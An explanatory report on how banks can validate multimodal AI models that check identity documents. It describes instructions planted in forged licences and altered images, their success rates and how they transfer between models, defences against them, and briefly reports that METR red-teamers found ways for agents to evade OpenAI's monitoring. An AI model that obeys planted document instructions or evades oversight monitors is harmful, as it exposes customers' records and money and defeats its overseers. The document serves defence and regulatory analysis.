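An attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% per attempt, the chance over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The table also shows the two rates from OpenAI's tests.

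| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 3% | 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 26% | 64% | 98% |
| 3.77% | 44% | 85% | Over 99.9% |

If the bank let each applicant submit a document only three times, and each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would fall from 64% to about 6%. But a fraudster can apply under several names, or open an account with the model's supplier and practise there.

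Real attempts are not independent. If they were, an attacker with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a 79% chance of succeeding by the eighth attempt. VentureBeat reports a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts without extra safeguards, and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios probably resisted almost every attempt while others failed quickly, so assuming independence can exaggerate what an attacker gains by retrying a difficult target.

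Reuse has the opposite effect. A fraudster who has found a document that works can use it again, so the next attempt has more than a 2% chance of working. When Chen and colleagues moved their successful texts to other documents with different questions, the texts kept about two thirds of their success rate against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Images they developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker may not need to know which model the bank uses.

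Suppose fraudsters submit 100 forged licences with planted instructions. If each had an independent 2% chance of working, the bank would open about two fraudulent accounts and lose $8,000. If they all reused a text that worked two thirds of the time, it would open about 67 and lose $268,000. The 2% measures how hard it is to find a working text, so a validator who reported only that figure would leave out the damage fraudsters could do by reusing one.

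### Defences that lower the success rate

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that searches for planted instructions they will obey. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that such training can help a lot, but the bank depends on its supplier to do it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

A bank can add its own defences around the model. Chen and colleagues tried several against the images they had developed for the tool test, and the table shows how often the attack still succeeded. In the last two rows, another model first extracted the document's text, and the main model then received both the text and the image.

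| Added defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| An instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Halving the image's resolution, then enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with suspected instructions removed, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

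Of these defences, the one that worked best for GPT-5.5 worked worst for the other two models, so a bank that changed supplier would have to choose its defences again. Attacks could also succeed more often than the tests showed, because the researchers developed the images against undefended models, and an attacker who knew about a defence could revise the text to get past it.

Yang and colleagues tested a defence that covers random parts of several copies of a picture and combines the model's answers. It reduced their attack's success rate to below 10% on the five older models they tested it on. On a licence, however, the covered part might contain the only evidence of forgery.

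Detectors look for planted instructions before the main model acts on a document. In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) showed existing multimodal models a few examples and had them do this. The best results were 99.28% accuracy on images and 90.91% on text, with no false alarms on harmless images. But about 1,000 of those harmless images were yoga poses, and a detector might flag forms and bills more often because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as where to sign or how to pay. No false alarms in 1,000 images is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would flag about 3,000 of the hypothetical bank's honest applicants a year. The attacks came from fixed collections, whereas a real attacker could aim a planted instruction at the detector, since it is also a language model reading the document.

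### Defences that limit the damage

Other defences limit what a model can do after it obeys a planted instruction. The bank can give documents only to a model with no tools, then have ordinary software take the few details it needs from the model's output and look up the applicant. The model can still return a false name or verdict, but it cannot search the database or open an account.

Bulatov goes further in *KYC in the age of LLMs*, arguing that language models should never receive raw identity documents. Bulatov is chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells the alternative, software that extracts text without treating any of it as a command. The technical point is sound, but such software also copies any planted sentence, so the danger returns if the bank then gives the text to a language model. A bank that followed this advice would also lose the general model's main advantage,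 its ability to read unfamiliar documents.

Fixed output formats strengthen the separation. If a model can return only a valid date and one of three verdicts, it cannot include another customer's address or an instruction for the next system. Names and addresses can't be restricted this tightly, so software should treat them as plain text wherever they go. But a format controls only what the model returns. TrendAI warned that documents can become a means of attack "even when guarded with strict schemas", which are rules about the form of data. An agent could read the wrong record and still return a correctly formatted answer, or return a false verdict of "genuine", which the format would allow.

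Narrow permissions keep an agent from opening the wrong record. The bank's software can give the agent access to one applicant's file for the duration of one check and refuse every other request. The database or the surrounding software has to enforce this limit, because a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to open only one file is another instruction that the model may fail to follow.

Human approval can also limit damage, but how well it works depends on who decides when to ask for it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without a policy on when to get the user's approval. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests used ambiguous tasks rather than planted instructions, but they show the weakness of letting the model decide when to ask. Software that blocks every payment until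 a person approves it avoids that weakness. The person still needs to see the original document and the exact payment, because a planted instruction could also shape the model's summary.

### What a validator should ask for

When a defence lowers the success rate of attacks, a validator should ask for test results from the complete system, with every defence switched on and testers able to adapt their attacks to the defences. The results should include the success rate for one attempt and for a stated number of attempts, and how often a successful document works again with another applicant's details. Testers should also combine channels, for example by sending a message and an image together.

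Defences that limit damage need a different test, in which the validator assumes the attack has already worked. The validator replaces the model's output with the most harmful output its format and tools allow, such as a request for another customer's record, and checks whether the bank's software refuses it. This test requires no attack text, and its result remains valid when the supplier updates the model, provided the bank doesn't change the software or the permissions.

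The same test, applied to a model that judges documents, would replace its verdict on a known forgery with "genuine". Restricting the model's output format or permissions would not prevent this, because the model must be able to accept applicants, so the bank needs other evidence about the document. Suppose the bank also uses a dedicated document checker that misses 5% of forgeries and does not follow written instructions. Of 100 forged licences that fooled the general model, about five would also get past the checker.

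For an agent, even a very low success rate may be too high. If 100 of the hypothetical bank's applicants each planted one instruction, and each instruction had the 0.21% chance of success from OpenAI's tests, the chance of at least one success would be about 19%. A bank might accept that risk if one success meant a single $4,000 loss. If one success could expose every customer's records, the validator should insist on narrower permissions before the bank uses the agent.

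## Who can challenge the system independently, and with what access

A validator who wants narrower permissions for an agent will get them only if the bank has to listen. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies therefore define effective challenge by the reviewers' expertise, independence and standing. SR 26-2 does not cover general multimodal models, but the OCC's guide for examiners includes independent challenge, so a bank should expect them to ask about it. The bank's reviewers did not build the model, can't inspect most of it and have no say over its next version.

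### Expertise, independence and standing

Expertise is the easiest of the three to buy. A team reviewing a system that checks driving licences needs statisticians to measure its error rates, someone who knows how forgers work, and someone who can attack a language model. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to generative AI and that evaluating it takes different skills. This goes too far for a narrow task, because a miss rate on forged licences means the same thing whatever kind of model produced it. His argument applies better to planted instructions, because someone who has spent ten years checking default forecasts may never have tried to make a model ignore its instructions.

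The agencies accept that banks use outside experts, provided the bank oversees them and connects their work with the rest of its model risk management. The bank still needs someone who can tell a thorough attack test from a weak one. In the tests of altered photographs, GPT-5.4 resisted the weakest attack almost every time but usually failed against the strongest, so an outside tester could honestly report either result, depending on which attack they used.

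SR 26-2 deals with conflicts inside the bank, such as a validator who reports to the head of the team that built the model. Independence is harder to achieve with a foundation model, because much of what the validator knows about it comes from the company selling it. The bank's own tools can cause a similar problem. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor responding to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, warned that effective challenge is "quietly dissolved" when an AI monitor shares models or data with the system it evaluates. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound and applies to any language model that grades another.

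Standing is the weakest of the three. A validator can persuade the bank to rewrite a prompt, add a separate document checker, reduce an agent's permissions or stop using the model, but none of this obliges the supplier to fix the model. If the validator finds a type of altered image that the model always accepts, the supplier may fix the flaw in the next version or may have other priorities.

The validator's main power is therefore to refuse approval, which depends on the bank having a fallback. The hypothetical bank receives about 2,700 applications a day. If it has dismantled its old document checker, rejecting the new model means stopping remote account opening, and few executives would do that over a weakness no criminal has yet exploited. The money a bank spends on keeping the old checker running therefore also helps keep its validators independent.

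### What a supplier will and won't show

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 asks banks to validate suppliers' products even if they can't see the code. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) found that some model risk professionals worried about how the agencies had rewritten this guidance for banks that rely heavily on outside models.

A bank using a generative model has to look elsewhere for guidance, mainly to the three agencies' *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). It covers business arrangements with outside companies, whatever technology they supply, from planning and choosing a supplier to contract, monitoring and termination. The agencies suggested that banks negotiate for audit rights, performance information and notice of important changes. They also recognised that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. In that case it can look for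 other evidence, add its own controls, find another supplier or decide whether it can accept the risk.

The table shows what a bank can typically expect from the supplier of a large commercial model. Individual contracts vary.

| Evidence | Can the bank get it? | What a validator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of the model | Yes | Measure error rates and attack success rates on the bank's own documents |
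| System card | Yes, it is usually public | See which tests the supplier ran and which it left out |
| Outside audit of the supplier's security | Usually, in confidence | Check how the supplier protects data, but not how the model treats forgeries |
| A fixed version | For a limited time | Repeat a test on the same model |
| Details of what changed in an update | Seldom | Decide how much to retest |
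| Training data | No | Check whether the test pictures were in it |
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Only if the supplier publishes them | Calculate which alterations would fool the model |
| Reports of attacks on other customers | Seldom | Test for an attack before it reaches the bank |

The first row matters most because paid use is enough for a bank to run nearly all the tests that validation requires, including repeated runs and attacks by people who adapt to the defences. The bank should get written permission first, because suppliers' terms often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

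The missing evidence would help the validator more than a thief. A thief can buy the same access as the validator but needs to find only one document that gets past the system, while the validator is trying to show that such documents are rare.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, solve some of these problems. A bank can keep one version for as long as it likes and search it directly for weaknesses, but attackers can search an identical copy. The model's origin may also raise questions, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

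### Evaluators inside the developers

A few outside organisations now have far more access to these models than any bank does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

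| | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to get changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's validator | Paid use of the model and the supplier's documents | Reports inside the bank | Over the bank's use of the model only |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Persuasion and publicity |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays | Persuasion and publicity |
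| A resident bank examiner | A legal right to the bank's records | Findings are confidential | Formal findings and, in serious cases, orders |

METR's access at Anthropic is comparable to that of bank examiners, but it doesn't have their authority, because it is there by agreement and a bank cannot send its examiners away.

METR's recent work shows how greater access can change a reviewer's conclusions. In October it reviewed an Anthropic report claiming that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A bank that read only the public version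 could not have discovered this.

Publicity can also partly make up for a lack of formal power. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers with three weeks of deep access had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A validator at one bank would be unlikely to get as much from a supplier.

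Such reports might help banks judge whether a supplier tests its models honestly, or how often a model goes beyond what its user has authorised, which matters if the bank plans to use it as an agent. But these evaluators mostly study whether developers could lose control of their models. An evaluator could correctly find no sign of misalignment in a model that accepts 30% of forged licences.

Timing is another difficulty. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every 17 weeks, the evaluator needs six weeks to study it, and publication takes another four. The bank would receive the report seven weeks before the model is replaced.

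The 2023 guidance on third parties lets banks share the work of examining a supplier. A group of banks could therefore negotiate better access than any of them could get alone, and hire one assessor to attack each new version of the model with forged and altered documents. The banks would need the full results, including the number of attempts and the defences in place. Each bank would still have to test its own prompts, software and permissions, which the assessor would not see.

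### Leaving attackers to the security team

The best defense of model risk guidance against the complaint that validation misses altered images and planted instructions is that validation was never meant to catch attackers. Validators check whether a model works in its intended use, and banks have security specialists to deal with attackers. This defense is right about who has the skills, but it holds only if security rules require someone to test what the model does with hostile documents.

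In the United States, the most relevant guidance on logins is *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which bank supervisors coordinate their examinations. The guidance replaced documents from 2005 and 2011 that concentrated on online banking customers, and extended the same approach to employees, outside companies and automated connections. The FFIEC advised banks to assess their risks, use several layers of security and, where one factor is not enough, require multi-factor authentication or something equally strong. Like SR 26-2, the guidance is not binding.

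Layered authentication protects an existing account well, because a thief who fools the voice check on a phone line may still need the customer's device. It does little against an impostor who opened the account. The FFIEC did not ask banks to test whether a model misreads altered images or follows instructions written in them.

Banks also have a firmer obligation, under the federal *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, to regularly test the key controls that protect customer information. People independent of the security programme's developers must conduct or review those tests. An agency can require a bank that falls short to submit a corrective plan. These standards clearly apply to an agent that can read the customer database, but much less clearly to a model that accepts a forged licence from someone opening a new account, because the impostor sees nobody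 else's records.

Europe goes further by having testers attack live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study who might attack the institution and how, and testers then imitate those attackers against the systems behind its critical functions. This lasts at least 12 weeks, and most of the institution's staff don't know about it. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, is similar. Supervisors ask selected firms to take part, and accredited companies do the work. CBEST has no pass mark, but the firm agrees a plan to fix what those companies find.

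Neither scheme requires anyone to submit an altered licence or a planted instruction. Testers may do so if their research shows that criminals use these methods, and FinCEN's reports of AI-made identity documents would give them a reason. Such a test has an advantage over validation because skilled people attack the complete system and change their approach when an attack fails. They could well have found the flaw in the banking assistant whose web page ran an attacker's code.

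But the testers are looking for a way to reach something critical, so once one planted instruction has worked, they have little reason to try it another 500 times. They can show a bank that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The tests are also far apart. If the supplier replaced the model three times a year, the bank would go through about nine versions between tests.

This division of labour therefore leaves a gap in testing the documents that applicants upload. Security teams mostly try to keep unauthorised people out of the bank's systems, but the bank invites applicants to submit documents. Validators measure errors on past applications, and fraud investigators count losses after they happen. Each group could reasonably assume that another tests hostile documents. Singapore's draft guidelines reduced this danger by calling for a cybersecurity review alongside the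 independent review. A bank elsewhere could make one person responsible for testing hostile documents, with security staff preparing the attacks and validators deciding how many are needed.

### How much a human reviewer adds

Researchers have found that people are poor at checking identity documents, yet banks often present human review as the independent check on a model. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a related test, and their accuracy did not depend on how long they had done the job.

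If reviewers at the hypothetical bank made the same mistake as often on the 4,750 fraudulent applications its detector flags, they would release about 665. With the 250 that the detector missed, the bank would accept 915 fraudulent applications a year, or 18% of the total instead of 5%. Reviewers might do better because they would have more evidence than a face, such as the document and the applicant's phone records. They mainly help the 9,950 honest applicants, most of whom the bank would otherwise turn away.

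Specialist training can help. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of possible matches produced by software that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and officers who used the system every day did about the same. Experienced facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. A bank searching for applicants who already have an account under another name would face the same task.

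Reviewers also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings, supposedly from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82% and 46%. Bank reviewers do different work, but they often have less training and less time. A simple precaution is to have them record their own judgment before they see the model's output.

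Mismatched faces are even harder to catch when they are rare. *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) found that people missed a larger share of them when 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when half were, and a second look did not remove the effect. About a third of the bank's flagged cases are fraudulent, so the people reviewing them should stay fairly alert, but anyone checking accepted applications would hardly ever see a fraud.

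Certavixx Technologies described a further stage, in which human oversight still exists on paper but has become routine approval. It offered no data, but a bank can check how often its own reviewers overturn the model's flags. About 68% of the hypothetical detector's flags are wrong, so careful reviewers should overturn roughly that share. If reviewers overturned only 10%, or 1,470, at least 8,480 honest applicants would still be refused, and the review would mostly add delay. An examiner could ask for the overturn rate without knowing how the model works.

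### When many banks use one supplier

A bank's validator sees the risk to one bank. Suppose ten banks each face a 10% chance in a given year that somebody finds a document the bank's identity check always accepts. On average, one bank a year will have the problem, whether or not the banks share a model. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that five or more have it in the same year is about 0.2%. If all ten use the same model and any such document works on all of them, the chance is 10%.

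If every fraudulent applicant at the ten banks then used that document and each bank lost the $20 million calculated earlier, the losses would total $200 million. No bank's validation report would show the difference between the two situations, because each bank's own risk is the same in both.

The FSB consulted in June 2026 on 12 sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes how they cover both an institution's overall governance and the stages of developing and using AI. The FSB has since published the final version, according to the Bank of Japan (2026).

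Two responses to the consultation identified limits to this approach. The Cyber Risk Institute pointed out that practices within each institution may not fully address risks that arise across many institutions. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, said in its *Response to Consultation* that the FSB had overlooked "correlated control failure", in which institutions' methods of checking AI are concentrated in the same way as the AI itself. For example, ten banks might use different models to verify licences but buy their attack tests from one company. If those tests left out a type of altered image, all ten banks would miss it.

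Changing suppliers is only a partial remedy. Some documents that fooled one commercial model also fooled others, and two identity-check companies may rely on the same foundation model without telling their customers. Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, because one correction can protect every bank that uses it. That protection arrives sooner if the first bank to discover an attack reports it and the supplier warns the rest.

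Supervisors, unlike validators, can see across banks. The Bank Service Company Act lets the federal bank agencies examine many services that outside companies perform for banks as if the banks performed them. Congress passed the law in 1962 with tasks such as bookkeeping in mind, so a foundation model's developer might dispute whether it applies. The agency that supervises credit unions has no comparable power, and as of February 2025 Congress had not acted on a recommendation to grant it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

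The EU can directly oversee technology companies that it designates as critical to finance. Its first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use foundation models through those clouds, so supervisors may be able to examine how a model is delivered before they can examine how its developer trained it.

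### What examiners asked in 2026

Examiners' questions about AI have focused on control. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report from June, says the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their higher-risk uses of AI. Examiners asked whether a tool could access or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and who had the authority to do it. They also asked whether suppliers' subcontractors met the bank's standards, and how the bank would leave a supplier after a security breach.

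Anand and colleagues report that by October, all three federal agencies were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defence, and control of increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The concern arose partly because the security company CrowdStrike had said that a person in China probably used AI agents in a hack on South Korean banks.

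These questions help examiners assess defences that limit damage. An examiner who asks what an agent can access may find the weakness that let TrendAI use planted instructions to retrieve other people's records. The reported questions don't cover how often a model accepts altered documents, so a bank could answer them all well even if its model had never been tested on a hostile image. The reports rely on unnamed sources and may omit more technical questions, but a bank preparing for an examination would reasonably start with permissions and shutdown plans.

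State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella organisation published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many of these banks are small and buy their identity checks, so an examiner may be the first person to ask which model the product uses.

There is little public information about examiners' skills. The sources in The Daily Record's report said AI was advancing far faster than regulators normally learn and write rules. Staffing is also a concern. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. The regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners who visit banks, so the cut does not directly measure the loss of examiners.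 Head counts also don't measure how many remaining examiners could tell a good test of planted instructions from a poor one.

Some politicians think the larger problem is limits on examiners' authority. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could hinder oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

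### Existing tools or the wrong category

Many people in banking think supervisors already have the tools they need to oversee AI. Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, takes this view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that model risk and third-party risk management can remain effective if banks adapt them to models that change constantly and make decisions on their own. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because it can add to ordinary risks such as credit losses and compliance failures.

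American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) defends footnote 3 on similar grounds. It argues that existing expectations still apply and that fully validating these tools before use is "nearly impossible", because suppliers update them and people find new uses. It adds that going without AI is also a risk for a bank, since criminals use it without waiting for validation. That risk is a fair reason to approve a defensive tool quickly, with limits on its use, but a weaker reason to skip tests on a model that opens accounts, because there the bank is choosing to rely on the model.

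Banks manage models, software and purchased services under separate frameworks, and generative AI has features of all three. Hsu calls forcing it into one of them a category error, like treating every AAA-rated investment as low risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Ordinary corporate debt and complicated mortgage products could both be rated AAA, so investors did not notice how much risk was building up.

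Hsu warns that applying all three frameworks may still be a mistake if none of them deals with what is new. For example, an applicant might submit a licence with an instruction to the model planted in its text. The model risk team might measure the share of ordinary forgeries the model misses, the software team might confirm that the system runs reliably and that only authorised staff can change it, and the purchasing team might check the supplier's security audit. All three could do their work properly and still approve a system that follows instructions in an applicant's document.

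Hsu wrote in September 2025, seven months before SR 26-2, and its footnote 3 addresses only half of Hsu's argument. The agencies stopped treating generative AI as a model but did not say how to classify it instead, so a bank may move it to the software or supplier category.

Hsu says a bank can either combine its existing frameworks around each use of AI or build a new one for AI alone. For identity checks, combining existing frameworks seems enough, because most of the necessary methods already exist: error rates from validation, adaptive attacks from security testing, and access limits from software engineering. A separate framework might suit agents that move between many tasks and whose uses are hard to list in advance.

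In a May speech quoted by The Daily Record, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, noted that banks were relying on existing frameworks and said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". Examiners can already ask a bank how often attacks defeat its complete identity check, who measured this and whether that person could have stopped the launch. A bank that has no answer may get only a supervisory observation, though.

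## Who bears the loss when the decision is wrong

A bank pays nothing when a supervisor issues an observation, but a customer whose money is gone can demand it back, in court if necessary. The threat of having to pay could give banks a reason to test their models, whether or not any guidance covers them. The strength of that reason depends on the type of mistake. Detailed rules determine who pays when a model lets a thief in, but far fewer apply when it locks out an honest customer, who often gets no compensation.

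If a thief opens a new account under a stolen name, the bank normally bears its own loss, such as an overdraft the thief never repays, because the person named on the account never agreed to open it. Disputes are harder when a thief takes money from an existing customer.

### A $3,000 transfer from a consumer's account

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978, covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Suppose a thief steals a customer's phone and gets into the bank's app. The bank asks for a video of the customer's face before releasing $3,000. The thief replaces the camera feed with a fake video, the bank's multimodal model accepts it, and the bank releases the money.

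A payment is "unauthorized" under Regulation E if someone without authority starts it and the customer gains nothing from it. The customer's share of the loss then depends on how soon they report it.

| When the customer reports | Customer's share | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the phone is missing | Up to $50 | At least $2,950 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that lists the payment | Up to $500 | At least $2,500 |
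| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later thefts that an earlier report would have prevented | The rest |

The bank can't reduce its share of the loss by showing that the customer was careless with a password or that it validated the model well. It has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

The bank also has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. A face match, which the bank may offer as proof, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose impostors make 10,000 attempts a year and the model wrongly accepts 1% of them, or 100. Suppose also that 25 customers falsely deny payments they made themselves. The bank would then have 125 disputes over payments that passed the face check, and the customer would be telling the truth in 80% of them. The model's 99% success rate at stopping impostors is little help in judging these disputes,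 because all 125 payments passed the check.

If a scammer instead persuades the customer to send the $3,000, the payment normally counts as authorised because the customer started it. The customer then loses the full amount and the bank loses nothing, even if its fraud model failed to recognise the scam.

### A $300,000 business wire

For wires from business accounts, courts apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A bank must normally refund a payment its customer didn't authorise. But it can leave the loss with the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) sets out this test.

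Suppose a company has agreed that its wires require an employee's password and a face check. A thief steals the password with a phishing email, gets past the face-check model with an altered video and wires $300,000 abroad.

If a judge finds the procedure reasonable and the bank proves that it followed it in good faith, the company loses the whole $300,000. The company could avoid this loss by proving that the thief got no access or useful information from a source the company controlled, but the password came from its own employee. If the procedure was not reasonable, the bank must refund the $300,000 with interest, which would be $6,000 for six months at 4%.

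The judge decides what is reasonable by considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. A bank that compares faces with a general multimodal model has a weak case on the last point today, because few banks are known to do so. If the practice spreads, it will become easier to defend, even if the models are no harder to fool.

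The best-known decision is *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), where thieves sent $588,851 out of a construction company's account. The bank's software gave the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790, when the company's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank acted on the scores, and the appeals court found the procedure commercially unreasonable. Comerica lost a 2011 case because it couldn't prove good faith after sending dozens of fraudulent wires in a few hours for a company that rarely sent any. BancorpSouth won in 2014 against a customer that had lost $440,000 after declining an offer to require two employees for each payment.

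In the $300,000 example, the face check is part of the agreed procedure. A fraud model that screens payments in the background may not be, since customers often don't know it exists. If the thief deceived only that model, the bank could still say it had followed the agreed procedure. The company would have to argue that the procedure was unreasonable without effective screening, or that the bank had ignored warnings.

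The bank would be in a worse position if an instruction planted in a false invoice led its own agent to release the wire without the face check. The bank would not have followed the procedure, so it could not leave the loss with the company.

Banks try to settle in advance who bears the loss. In Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), customers accept that the security procedure is "commercially reasonable and appropriate for me". But under Article 4A, a judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, and a bank and its customer generally can't change that rule by contract, so the clause protects the bank less than it appears to.

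### What validation evidence would matter in court

Validation evidence matters more for the wire than for the $3,000 transfer. The consumer gets a refund however well the bank tested its model, unless the bank can show that the payment was authorised. For the wire, the tests help show whether the procedure was reasonable. Clarkston's *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks* advises banks to document such procedures and follow them consistently.

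The most useful report would cover the whole system as it stood on the day of the theft. It would include how often skilled testers got a false video accepted, and how that rate compared with the rates for alternatives such as a dedicated face matcher or a call to a known number. It would also cover what the bank changed as a result.

The bank also needs records of the disputed payment. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) recommends keeping clear records of how the customer reached the account, which authentication steps took place and how the payment began. If the bank uses a multimodal model, those records should include the video and the model's full answer. Without them, an expert may not be able to tell whether the thief deceived the model or got in some other way.

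Testing can also produce evidence against the bank. If a tester reported in March that the model accepted a third of substituted videos, and the bank changed nothing, the bank would struggle to defend itself against a claim over a theft in June. Customers can usually obtain a bank's own reports in a lawsuit, although examiners' findings are confidential. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the bank test less, which would be risky for wires because the bank has to prove its good faith and would have little evidence of it.

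Guidance can matter in court even when it isn't binding. The judges in the Patco and BancorpSouth cases referred to the FFIEC's authentication guidance when they considered what banks should have done. A customer deceived through a general multimodal model can't use SR 26-2 in the same way, because its footnote 3 excludes the model.

### New York's case against Citibank

A lawsuit in New York could move many consumer wires from Article 4A to Regulation E. The state's attorney general sued Citibank in 2024, alleging that it had weak security, reacted badly to fraud alerts and summarily rejected victims' claims, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief supporting Citibank* (2025). Citibank answered that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't apply because Congress excluded wire transfers from it.

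Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order* of January 21, 2025 rejected that argument. He read the exclusion as covering the movement of money between banks, but not the online instruction that takes it out of the consumer's account. If a thief took the $3,000 by online wire, a consumer who reported it promptly would lose at most $50 under his reading, but could lose all $3,000 under Citibank's if the bank had followed a reasonable procedure.

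Congress wrote the exclusion before online banking existed, so both readings have some support. Its wording refers to transfers that banks make over a wire service, which favours New York's reading. But courts and regulators have long treated a consumer's wire as one transaction under Article 4A, and Cozen O'Connor notes that courts in California still do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued for New York's reading in a brief in *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, then moved to withdraw it in March 2025.

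Oetken allowed an early appeal. He thought Citibank would lose but that its arguments "merit serious consideration", according to Law360's *The People of the State of New York, by Letitia James*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard the case on April 6, 2026. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reported that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank. As of May 4, the court had not ruled, and Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year.

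Banks warn that more liability would lead them to limit online wires, charge more for them or stop offering them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). The concern is reasonable because a wire is hard to reverse and a liable bank would hold more payments for checking. An argument for bank liability is that the bank, unlike the consumer, can test its authentication model.

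### Customers who were tricked into paying

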